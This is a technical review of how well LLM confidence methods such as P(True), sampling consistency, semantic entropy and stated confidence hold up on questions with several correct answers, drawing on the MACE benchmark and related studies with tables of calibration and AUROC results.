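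Alternatively, the model may check an answer by recalling its own and comparing the two. A model that did only this would reply "True" to acetaminophen whenever it recalled acetaminophen, which is 30% of the time in the headache example, so P(True) would equal the generation probability. If it recalled its own answer half the time and otherwise judged the drug directly, with a score of 0.95, P(True) would be about 0.63. Recall is easier to avoid when the model can test the answer against a rule. It can check whether 51 is composite by looking for factors, without thinking of any other composite number, but there is no similar test for whether someone held a political office.

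A fourth condition is that the beliefs are coherent, which can't be taken for granted. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' probability judgments often break the rules of probability in ways that resemble human errors. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold among them. A model that breaks these rules could also assign a probability of 0.9 to Canberra being the capital of Australia and 0.8 to Sydney, although only one city can be right.

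*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) corrects for this by having the model generate rival answers and dividing the stated confidence by the total across all the answers. This makes sense when only one answer can be right. If acetaminophen and ibuprofen were each given 0.9, dividing by their total of 1.8 would reduce both to 0.5, again splitting confidence between valid answers. The paper generalises the formula to allow for rival answers that may not exclude each other.

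An experimental result also counts against a general claim about second queries. Goloburda and colleagues built 539 sets of related questions, each including one question with a single correct answer and one with several, such as a question asking for either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. They tested 16 confidence methods on five models and scored them with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 if a method rejects wrong answers in the best possible order and 0 if it does no better than random rejection.

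| Method | Single-answer questions | Multi-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.580 | 0.417 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 |
| Two-step stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 |

The two-step method, which asks for a number after the model has answered, had the largest drop of the 16 methods. It remained competitive when used with GPT-4.1 but did very poorly with Llama 3.3 70B. The study did not test P(True), so it does not directly contradict the argument about True/False queries. The multi-answer figures come only from multi-answer questions, so an equal fall in every score could not have caused the drop, and the method had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

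### An unaffected score may not be calibrated

Extra valid answers can make a question easier, because the model needs to know only one of them. If it had an independent 50% chance of knowing each answer, its chance of knowing at least one would be 50% with one answer, 75% with two, 94% with four and 98% with six. The real gain is probably smaller, since a model that doesn't know one winner of an obscure prize may not know the others either. But if accuracy does rise, a calibrated score must rise too, or it becomes underconfident.

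One dataset in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) includes an extreme case, ambiguous yes-or-no questions for which both answers count as correct. A model that says "yes" half the time and "no" half the time has a consistency of 0.5, but the calibrated score for either answer is 1 because neither can be wrong.

A P(True) score can be badly calibrated on questions with several valid answers, even though its definition doesn't depend on the number of answers. A table in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) lists the probability of the "True" token as handling multiple correct answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to produce this score on addition and subtraction problems with one answer each, then tested it on questions such as naming any prime below 208. Median accuracy was 21% on the training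 problems and 65% on the multi-answer questions.

The score was far too low on the multi-answer questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, a measure similar to ECE, was 38.4 percentage points. A constant score chosen on the training problems had a smaller gap, 31.1. On multiplication and division problems, which have one answer each, the gap for the "True" token was only 7.1. Since the multi-answer questions were also easier and involved different mathematics, the extra answers may not be what lowered the score. Lin and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to its training problems.

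### Ranking in a mixed set of questions

Differences between question types also affect AUROC, although AUROC ignores calibration. Suppose a model answers 100 questions that each have one correct answer and 100 that each have six. It gets 50 of the single-answer questions and 80 of the six-answer questions right. Within each type, its confidence method gives the same high score to 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the same low score to the rest, so AUROC is 0.80 for each type.

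On single-answer questions, the high score is 0.8 and the low score is 0.2, which are calibrated. The table shows what happens when the scores on six-answer questions fall, stay flat or rise:

| Scores on six-answer questions | High score | Low score | Average confidence (accuracy 0.80) | AUROC on all 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall to one sixth | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Fall to one half | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
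| Stay flat | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Rise to match accuracy | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

When the scores fall to one sixth, every answer to a six-answer question ranks below every answer to a single-answer question, so all 80 correct answers to six-answer questions rank below all 50 wrong answers to single-answer questions. This puts 4,000 of the 9,100 pairs of correct and wrong answers in the wrong order, and AUROC drops below chance even though the method still ranks answers well within each type.

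Flat scores avoid that loss but miss the gain from using the fact that six-answer questions are easier. They also reduce coverage. With a flat score of 0.80, a service that shows only answers scoring at least 0.9 would reject every answer to the six-answer questions, although 94% of those answers are correct.

A score that stays flat can also have a lower AUROC than one that falls. If a verification method had an AUROC of 0.70 within each type and its scores did not change with the answer count, its AUROC on the mixed set would also be 0.70. The generation score that fell by half would still have a higher AUROC, 0.75, because it ranks answers better within each type.

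## The controlled experiment with one, two, four and six correct answers

The MACE benchmark is the most direct test of how verification scores respond to extra valid answers. Wang and colleagues wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers and tested 15 confidence methods on them. In most models, P(True) changed less than consistency did as the number of correct answers increased. But P(True) was far higher than accuracy in the one model for which they tabulate accuracy, and it ranked answers less well when they mixed questions with different answer counts.

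### Building questions with a fixed answer count

Every question asks the model to name one thing that meets a condition, and the researchers raise the number of correct answers by loosening the condition. For example, "Name one square number between 110 and 130" has one correct answer, 121. Raising the upper limit to 150 makes 144 correct too. A limit of 200 gives four correct answers, and a limit of 260 gives six.

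| Domain | What the model has to name | How the answer count grows |
|---|---|---|
| Award | A person who received a given award | Wider range of years |
| Office | A person who took up a given political office | Wider range of years |
| Region | A first-level division of a given country, such as a state or province | Wider range of areas in km² |
| Math | A prime, square, cube, Fibonacci or triangular number | Wider numerical interval |
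| River | A country that a given river flows through | More rivers in the question |
| Language | A country where a given language is predominant | More languages in the question |

Each domain has 500 questions for each answer count. A river rarely flows through exactly six countries, so the river questions name up to three rivers, and any country that one of them flows through is a correct answer. The language questions work the same way.

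The experiment depends on complete answer lists. If a list omits a valid answer, the grader marks a correct reply as wrong, and the question is in the wrong group. The facts outside the math domain come from Wikidata, a public database with many gaps, so the researchers kept only subjects whose records looked complete, such as awards with one winner a year and no missing years. These filters and a popularity cutoff reduced 8,422 awards to 206, and manual checks reduced them to 175. The Nobel Prize in Physics would not qualify under the one-winner rule, although the paper uses the shared 1995 prize as its main example.

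The nine models are four sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters), two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion), DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For consistency and semantic entropy, Wang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. GPT-4o matched the samples by meaning and graded the answers against the lists of correct answers. Its grades closely matched those of human judges on 300 cases (Cohen's kappa 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o also graded its own answers, but the prompt included the correct answers, which left little room for favouritism.

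### What else changes with the answer count

Wang and colleagues argue that their fixed templates keep difficulty comparable across answer counts. But loosening a condition also changes how hard an answer is to verify. Verifying that someone won an award between 1990 and 1996 takes only a rough date, while verifying that they won it in 1993 takes the exact year. Allowing any of three rivers can make verification harder, because the model has to rule out all three before rejecting a country.

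The answer being judged also changes, because the model picks its own answer each time, and a wider range may let it pick a person or number it knows better. A stricter test would ask whether 121 is correct for each of the four intervals above. Any change in P(True) would then come from the question rather than from a different choice of answer. MACE does not include this test, so its averages combine the effect of the answer count with these other changes.

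The wording also favours verification. "Name one" implies that any valid answer will do, so a model should be less likely to reject acetaminophen just because ibuprofen is also right. The results may not apply to questions that seem to ask for a single answer.

### Results for Llama 3.1 70B

Wang and colleagues report the most detailed results for this model. All figures are unweighted averages over the six domains, on a scale from 0 to 100.

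| | 1 answer | 2 answers | 4 answers | 6 answers | Change from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 | +13.7 |
| Consistency | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 | −15.4 |
| Semantic entropy, as confidence | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 | −15.6 |
| Perplexity score | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 | −6.6 |
| Number stated with the answer | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 | −2.5 |
| P(True) from logits | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 | −3.8 |
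| Sampled P(True) with a candidate list | 88.1 | 87.9 | 87.1 | 87.9 | −0.2 |
| Self-Ask | 63.6 | 60.9 | 56.1 | 54.4 | −9.2 |

The perplexity score is sequence likelihood corrected for length. Its decline fits the rise in this model's first-token entropy.

Consistency falls by more than accuracy rises. It is 3.3 points too high with one correct answer and 25.8 points too low with six.

Wang and colleagues say that double-turn methods decline noticeably less than single-turn methods. On average, the six double-turn scores do fall less from one to six correct answers, by 4.2 points compared with 11.1 for the nine single-turn scores. But the example they give, sampled P(True) with a candidate list, is the most stable of the six, and the two groups overlap. Self-Ask, a double-turn method, falls more than the single-turn perplexity score, and P(True) from logits, also double-turn, falls more than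 the confidence number stated with the answer.

Self-Ask and P(True) both show the model the question and its answer, so both should be stable if the probability-splitting argument is right. But Self-Ask falls more than twice as far as P(True). The two queries differ in wording and in whether the model gives a number or a verdict, and the study does not test which difference matters.

The largest drop in score, from 81.9 to 56.9, is for a single-turn method that asks for several candidate answers with a confidence number for each. This may be because the model divides its stated confidence among the candidates. If so, a model can also split its stated confidence when the prompt places valid answers side by side.

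### Stable but overconfident

P(True) from logits is 31.2 points above accuracy on single-answer questions and 13.7 points above it on six-answer questions. The gap narrows mostly because accuracy rises by 13.7 points. A calibrated score would have risen by the same amount, but P(True) fell by 3.8 points.

The candidate list makes P(True) more stable but more overconfident. The sampled version is 40.1 points too high with one correct answer and 26.2 points too high with six. A program that gave every answer a score of 88 would be equally overconfident and even more stable, so a steady average score is not evidence that the method works well.

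Self-Ask's average confidence across all four answer counts is 58.8, the closest to the average accuracy of 56.3. But its confidence is 15.6 points too high on single-answer questions and 7.3 points too low on six-answer questions, so the errors partly cancel in the average.

These averages also combine the scores of right and wrong answers, which hides part of the decline. If P(True) averaged 90 for correct answers and 69 for wrong ones, the overall average at 48.0% accuracy would be 79, close to the reported 79.2. At 61.7% accuracy, it would rise to 82 because more answers are correct. The reported average is 75.4, so in this example the scores must have dropped by about 6.6 points, not 3.8. The averages understate the decline in consistency for the same reason. Wang and colleagues do not report separate averages for correct and wrong answers, which would show whether a correct answer gets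 a lower P(True) when there are more other valid answers.

### P(True) moves in different directions in different models

Six of the nine models let the researchers read P(True) from logits:

| Model | P(True), 1 answer | P(True), 6 answers | Change in P(True) | Change in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.8 | 46.8 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.1 | 49.5 | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69.5 | 78.5 | +9.0 | −3.7 |
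| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.2 | 73.9 | −1.3 | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.1 | 45.7 | −7.4 | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.2 | 75.4 | −3.8 | −15.4 |

P(True) falls less than consistency in five of the six models. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, where P(True) falls by 7.4 points and consistency by 5.6. The Qwen2.5 7B result is weak evidence either way because its consistency barely changes, which leaves little dilution for a second query to avoid.

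Comparing only the results for one and six correct answers can also miss changes in between. Qwen2.5 72B's P(True) drops from 75.2 to 68.8 at four answers, then rises to 73.9 at six. Probability splitting cannot explain this rise, since splitting should only get worse with more answers.

For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the researchers could only sample verdicts. GPT-4o shows the clearest contrast between the two approaches. Its consistency falls from 70.1 to 52.6, while its sampled P(True) rises from 64.3 to 70.4. DeepSeek-V3's consistency falls from 81.1 to 73.2, and its sampled P(True) rises slightly, from 64.3 to 66.2.

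Self-Ask's score is the same with six correct answers as with one for Qwen2.5 7B, but it is 9.6 points lower for Qwen2.5 72B and 10.5 points lower for Llama 3.1 8B. Both drops are larger than consistency's for the same models.

On average, the candidate list raised P(True) from logits in all six models at every answer count, even though it could have made valid answers compete again. In five of the six models, the increase was larger on six-answer questions than on single-answer ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it was 11.6 points with one correct answer and 20.2 with six. Seeing a list of plausible alternatives apparently made these models more likely to accept their own answer. The averages include wrong answers, though, so the list may have raised the scores of wrong answers too.

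### Why consistency falls more in larger models

Larger models lose more consistency as the answer count rises. In the Llama family, the drop is 5.6 points for the 8B model and 15.4 for the 70B model. Among the Qwen models, the drop grows steadily with size, from 1.2 to 5.6 points. GPT-4o-mini loses 3.6 points and GPT-4o loses 17.5.

Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models know more of the valid answers and alternate among them. A small model that knows only one of six Nobel laureates would keep naming that one, so its samples would still agree. To test this, they grouped each model's samples by meaning, added up the generation probabilities in each group and counted the groups with a total above 0.1. This count, which they call knowledge coverage, was higher in larger models, and the gap between larger and smaller models grew with the number of correct answers.

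The measure is a poor test of knowledge because it counts groups even when their answers are wrong. It is also calculated from the same samples as consistency, and samples that fall into more groups usually agree less, regardless of the model's knowledge. Counting only the distinct correct answers in each set of samples would be a better test.

The correlations between the number of groups and consistency are also mixed. In GPT-4o, questions with more groups tended to have lower consistency, with a rank correlation of −0.82 on single-answer questions and −0.68 on six-answer ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, which had the second-largest drop in consistency, the correlation was −0.39 on single-answer questions and only −0.06 on six-answer ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was positive throughout. Model size doesn't fully explain the drops either, because DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than Llama 3.1 70B but lost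 about half as much consistency.

### Ranking gets worse on mixed questions

A deployed system receives questions with different numbers of correct answers and usually doesn't know how many each one has. Wang and colleagues imitate this by pooling questions with one, two, four and six correct answers. They compute AUROC within each of the six domains and average the results, so a method can't improve its result by scoring easy domains above hard ones.

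| Model | P(True) from logits, single-answer | P(True) from logits, mixed | Consistency, single-answer | Consistency, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.2 | 71.0 | 78.4 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2 | 75.1 | 78.6 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.0 | 77.0 | 75.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.3 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9 | 68.5 | 81.5 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.9 | 66.7 | 80.2 | 75.3 |

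For Llama 3.1 70B, average consistency fell four times as far as average P(True), but P(True)'s ranking of answers worsened more, with a loss of 6.2 points of AUROC compared with 4.9 for consistency. Across the six models, P(True) lost 4.8 points on average and consistency lost 3.7.

For Qwen2.5 7B, average P(True) hardly changes, but AUROC still drops by 5.2 points. A stable average does not lower AUROC by itself, so P(True) is probably worse at telling right from wrong answers when a question has several correct ones. AUROC for the six-answer questions alone would confirm this or rule it out, but the paper reports AUROC only for pools that include the single-answer questions.

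The direction of change in P(True) also seems to affect how much AUROC falls. Qwen2.5 32B has the largest rise in P(True), 9.0 points, and the smallest loss of AUROC, 2.0 points. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest fall in P(True) and the largest loss of AUROC, both 7.4 points. The other four models lie between them on both measures. This matches the worked example of a mixed set, where AUROC was highest when scores rose with accuracy. Six models from two families are too few to establish the pattern.

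P(True) also does better relative to consistency on Qwen models than on Llama models. On mixed questions, it beats consistency for the 32B and 72B Qwen models and matches it for the 14B model, but trails it by more than eight points for both Llama models. Comparing the two methods only on Llama 3.1 70B would therefore underrate P(True).

Reading the verdict from logits ranked mixed questions better than sampling verdicts in all six models, by 0.9 to 7.3 points. The two versions have nearly identical averages, so the difference probably comes from the ordering that sampling loses. The candidate list helped less consistently. On mixed questions, it raised the AUROC of logit-based P(True) from 66.7 to 71.1 for Llama 3.1 70B and also helped Qwen2.5 7B, but it made ranking worse for the other three Qwen models and left Llama 3.1 8B unchanged.

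### Semantic Confidence Aggregation

Wang and colleagues propose a method of their own, Semantic Confidence Aggregation (SCA), which uses no second query. It samples 20 answers and groups them into clusters by meaning. If $p(s)$ is the sequence likelihood of sampled answer $s$, then cluster $C_m$ has the score

$$P(C_m) = \sum_{s \in C_m} p(s)$$

and the confidence for the question is the sum over all clusters whose score exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

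$$\text{Confidence} = \sum_{m:\,P(C_m) > \tau} P(C_m)$$

With $\tau = 0$, every cluster counts, so the confidence is the sum of the 20 sequence likelihoods and the program can skip the clustering. On Llama 3.1 70B, this version had an AUROC of 80.5 on single-answer questions and 76.7 on mixed ones. A threshold tuned on separate questions did no better on the mixed set.

The sum can exceed 1 because the method adds an answer's probability each time the answer appears. If "Acetaminophen" has a probability of 0.9 and appears in 18 of 20 samples, it contributes 16.2. SCA can rank questions by confidence, but its score is not a probability of being right. It also gives each question a single score, so it cannot distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same question.

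SCA does not escape probability splitting either. In the headache example, acetaminophen appears 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times. If their probabilities match those shares, they contribute 6 × 0.3 and 12 × 0.6, or 9.0 in total. The Tylenol question got 16.2 from its correct answers, although the model is equally accurate on both questions. In general, an answer with probability $g$ appears about $20g$ times and adds $g$ each time, for a contribution of $20g^2$. If $k$ correct answers share a total probability $A$ equally, their combined contribution is

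$$k \times 20\left(\frac{A}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{20A^2}{k}$$

This has the same factor of $1/k$ that lowers consistency. This factor may be why SCA's AUROC also falls on mixed questions, by 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

SCA still had the best AUROC on mixed questions in five of the six models, but its lead over the best existing method was small, between 0.8 and 1.7 points. On Qwen2.5 32B, P(True) from logits scored 77.0 and SCA 73.8. P(True)'s lead there is probably not due to chance, because the test set has about 9,600 questions. Wang and colleagues take it as a hint that sufficiently capable models benefit from a second query. The result for the larger Qwen2.5 72B counts against this, because SCA was ahead there by 78.4 to 76.3.

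### Other tests with several answers or ambiguous questions

MACE contains only English questions from a few templates, with short answers about fairly well-known subjects. All nine models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model, so the results may not hold for current systems. Other research on questions with several answers uses more varied questions, but most of it leaves out P(True).

The two-step stated confidence that Goloburda and colleagues tested is similar to Self-Ask. Their results by model show where its large drop on multi-answer questions came from. The figures are prediction-rejection ratios, and the last row is worked out from the five-model averages:

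| Model | Sequence likelihood, single-answer | Sequence likelihood, multi-answer | Two-step stated confidence, single-answer | Two-step stated confidence, multi-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.594 | 0.585 | 0.427 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.564 | 0.461 | 0.437 | 0.338 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.539 | 0.550 | 0.572 | 0.400 |
| Average of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

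Sequence likelihood hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, but the average for the two strongest models fell by more than half. This supports the MACE finding that extra valid answers hurt larger models more. The second query made matters worse for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, because its ratio fell sharply while sequence likelihood did not. GPT-4.1 gave only 28 wrong answers to single-answer questions and 44 to multi-answer questions, so a few badly ranked errors could change its ratio a lot.

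With more valid answers to these questions, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 76.3% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 94.8% to 91.8% for GPT-4.1. Goloburda and colleagues had rewritten the questions with identifying clues so that only one answer was correct, and those clues may have helped a model that knew the facts. The MACE questions mostly change a range or add a name, so they offer no comparable clue.

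A question can also have several possible answers because it is ambiguous. "When was that building constructed?" doesn't identify the building, so the right response is to ask which one is meant. In the tests by Goloburda and colleagues, the models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time. Low confidence is appropriate for an ambiguous question but a mistake for a headache question with two good answers.

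The second query did relatively better on ambiguous questions. On a mix of ambiguous and single-answer questions, two-step stated confidence had the highest ratio of the 16 methods for Qwen2.5 14B, at 0.528, compared with 0.442 for the next best. It also ranked first for Llama 3.3 70B, even though it did very poorly on that model when questions had several valid answers. These models may detect that a question is incomplete when prompted to judge an answer, even though they answered the question without pointing this out.

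*MAQA* (2024), the multi-answer dataset that supplied this study's original questions, also separates ambiguity from having several correct answers. It compares its world-knowledge questions with AmbigQA, a set of questions that people can interpret in more than one way. Moving from single-answer to multi-answer questions lowered AUROC much more on *MAQA* than on AmbigQA. The paper's explanation is that most ambiguous questions still call for a single answer, so a model that settles on one interpretation need not spread its probability across several answers. Results on ambiguous questions are therefore a poor substitute for results on questions with several valid answers.

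*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) found that likelihood was a less reliable guide on ambiguous questions, while repeated sampling significantly improved calibration. It counted an answer as correct if it fit any interpretation of the question. It left self-verification out of this comparison because the method had already shown much worse calibration on unambiguous questions, and because it was unclear how to word the verification query for a question with several meanings.

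The closest independent test of P(True) itself is the GPT-3 experiment by Lin and colleagues, where the scores were too low, whereas those of Llama 3.1 70B were too high. The two experiments differ in model, training and subject, so we cannot tell from them which of these determines whether P(True) is too high or too low.

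## Comparisons on questions with a single correct answer

When a question has only one correct answer, the model has no other correct answers to split probability among, so a second query can't help by avoiding that split. Verification is then worth running only if the model's judgment of an answer catches mistakes that scores from the answering step miss. P(True) beats likelihood by a wide margin on some multiple-choice tests, but on short-answer questions it usually ranks answers worse than consistency, semantic entropy or sequence likelihood.

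### Multiple-choice tests

Phalod's study is a preprint by one independent researcher. It compares P(True) with two likelihood scores on five small open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The questions come from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and from a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

Summed likelihood adds up the log-probabilities of each option's tokens, while length-normalised likelihood averages them. In both cases, a softmax over the options turns the results into probabilities, and the highest one is the confidence score. Suppose a question has two four-token options with total log-probabilities of −2 and −6. Summed likelihood gives the better option a confidence of 0.98, while length-normalised likelihood gives it 0.73. If the options had the same totals but eight tokens each, the length-normalised confidence would drop to 0.62. Length-normalised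 confidence therefore depends partly on the length of the options, which has little to do with whether the model is right.

The table gives AUROC for Phalod's default verification query:

| Test | Model | Length-normalised likelihood | Summed likelihood | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
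| ARC-Challenge | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

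P(True) does best with Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, where it leads summed likelihood by 0.133 and length-normalised likelihood by 0.331. On TruthfulQA, summed likelihood beats P(True) with all five models.

The ARC result looks less impressive when measured by AURC, where lower is better. For Qwen2.5-7B, P(True) scores 0.143, only slightly better than summed likelihood at 0.154, while length-normalised likelihood scores 0.364. For Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, P(True) has the better AUROC but summed likelihood has the better AURC.

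One reason is that the scores are for different answers. The verification query tests the option with the highest length-normalised likelihood, whereas Phalod evaluated summed likelihood on the options with the highest summed likelihood. AURC also depends on how accurate those answers are.

Phalod's main table gives accuracy only for the length-normalised picks, but the error rates show that the summed picks were more accurate on ARC for these three models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-confidence 80% of summed picks had an error rate of 23.5%. Even if every remaining pick were wrong, the overall error rate would be 38.8%, below the 39.8% for length-normalised picks. Asking the model to verify the summed picks would have given a cleaner comparison.

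The choice between the two methods also depends on how many questions a service is meant to answer. With errors limited to 10%, Qwen2.5-7B could answer 46.3% of the ARC questions using P(True) and 33.4% using summed likelihood. When it answered 80% of the questions, however, summed likelihood gave a lower error rate, 23.5% against 27.1%. On TruthfulQA, with the same 10% limit, the model could answer only 0.3% of the questions using P(True) and 11.8% using summed likelihood.

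### Where verification did harm

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is a Llama model trained to reason on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was lower with P(True) than with length-normalised likelihood (0.494 versus 0.614), and its AURC was higher (0.605 versus 0.514). The 95% interval for the difference in AUROC is 0.060 to 0.183, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence of harm on ARC is weaker. The interval for the change just includes zero, and the model got only 27.8% of the questions right, little better than guessing among four options. The test may also put this model at a disadvantage, because the model learned to write out its reasoning before answering, and Phalod scores the options and reads the verdict without letting it write anything.

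TinyLlama did even worse on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.363, which means a wrong answer usually got a higher P(True) than a correct one. A weak model may give a high P(True) to the test's misconceptions because they resemble statements that were common in its training data.

Other confidence methods also struggle with misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones, so the model nearly always repeated its answer, whether right or wrong. A second query could in principle catch a misconception that the model repeats in every sample, but the same mistaken belief may also lead the model to reply "True".

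### Better ranking with worse calibration

P(True) can improve ranking while making calibration worse. In this table, the first figure in each pair is for length-normalised likelihood and the second for P(True):

| Model | Test | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 → 0.886 | 0.166 → 0.239 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ARC-Challenge | 0.557 → 0.765 | 0.119 → 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 → 0.667 | 0.123 → 0.351 |
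| Phi-2 | ARC-Challenge | 0.547 → 0.759 | 0.134 → 0.064 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 → 0.494 | 0.399 → 0.340 |

Both Qwen models became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones but worse at estimating the chance that an answer is right. Phi-2 improved on both measures. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B showed the opposite pattern to Qwen, with a slightly better ECE but a P(True) that no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

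A service could still use Qwen2.5-7B's P(True) to decide which ARC answers to withhold. Adjusting the temperature on questions with known answers might improve its calibration, but Phalod tried that correction only on length-normalised likelihood.

### Short written answers

Wang and colleagues tested their 15 methods on 500 items from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the answers. AUROC is on a scale from 0 to 100:

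| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Consistency | 78.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 76.0 |
| Perplexity score | 75.7 |
| P(True) from logits, with a candidate list | 72.4 |
| P(True) from logits | 70.1 |
| Self-Ask | 67.4 |
| Sampled P(True) | 65.1 |
| Number stated with the answer | 64.0 |
| Sampled P(True), with a candidate list | 59.0 |

If about half the answers were correct, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 2 points. Consistency's 7.9-point lead over P(True) from logits is therefore probably real, but the 2.3-point gain from the candidate list could be chance. As before, reading the verdict from logits works better than sampling it. P(True) from logits also beats the confidence number the model states with its answer, so a paper that used only that number as its baseline would have reported that verification succeeded.

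P(True) also trailed in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which proposes a new version of semantic entropy. One of its tables compares existing methods on five sets of questions:

| Questions | P(True) | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.670 | 0.787 |
| SQuAD (questions written about Wikipedia passages) | 0.598 | 0.750 |
| Natural Questions | 0.647 | 0.724 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.573 | 0.841 |
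| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.790 | 0.842 |

The gap is largest on arithmetic and smallest on biomedicine. This may be because a one-word verdict gives the model too little room to check a calculation, whereas it only needs to recall a biomedical fact. On BioASQ, P(True) also beat ordinary entropy, which scored 0.678.

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, report some of the worst results for P(True). They tested Qwen3-8B on MKQA, a set of Natural Questions items that people translated into other languages. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.30 in Spanish, 0.43 in Russian and 0.60 in Japanese. Length-corrected sequence likelihood scored between 0.79 and 0.81 in all three.

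Kyriakou and colleagues describe P(True) as well calibrated but poor at ranking. The good calibration is probably an artefact of low accuracy. ECE was 0.19, 0.12 and 0.13 in the three languages, and the model's accuracy was 0.18, 0.13 and 0.12. Giving every answer a confidence of 0 would produce an ECE equal to the model's accuracy, so nearly all the scores were probably close to 0.

Yeom and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.862 from the same model on one set of factual questions, with a median score near 1. They compare the probabilities of the spellings of "True" with those of "False", whereas Kyriakou and colleagues use only the probability of the "true" token, which can be close to 0 because of the reply's format alone. This difference in scoring may explain much of the difference in results, but the questions and prompts also differ.

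### Verification against stated confidence

An early comparison favoured confidence numbers that the model states with its answer. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) studied chat models tuned with human feedback. They suspected that this tuning had made the models' token probabilities less reliable, so they looked for a better confidence score in the models' written output.

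They tested P(True), which they call the "Is True" probability, only on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. The service did not return token probabilities, so they estimated the score by sampling verdicts. For stated confidence, the model gives a number either with its answer (one-stage) or, as in Self-Ask, in a second turn (two-stage). SciQ is a set of science exam questions.

| Method | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, SciQ | ECE, TruthfulQA | AUC, TriviaQA | AUC, SciQ | AUC, TruthfulQA |
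|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is True" probability | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 | 0.826 | 0.677 | 0.384 |
| Agreement among 10 samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 | 0.869 | 0.752 | 0.418 |
| One-stage stated confidence | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 | 0.879 | 0.744 | 0.545 |
| Two-stage stated confidence | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 | 0.855 | 0.677 | 0.483 |

AUC here is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, not AUROC. Higher is better, and like AURC, it also depends on how accurate the answers are. This affects the comparison because the "Is True" method scores a single sampled answer, while the agreement method uses the most common of ten, which is likely to be more accurate.

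One-stage stated confidence beat the "Is True" probability on both measures in all three datasets. Asking for the stated confidence in a second turn instead made ECE worse each time. Asking for several guesses worked better. With four guesses in one stage, ECE on SciQ fell from 0.234 to 0.065.

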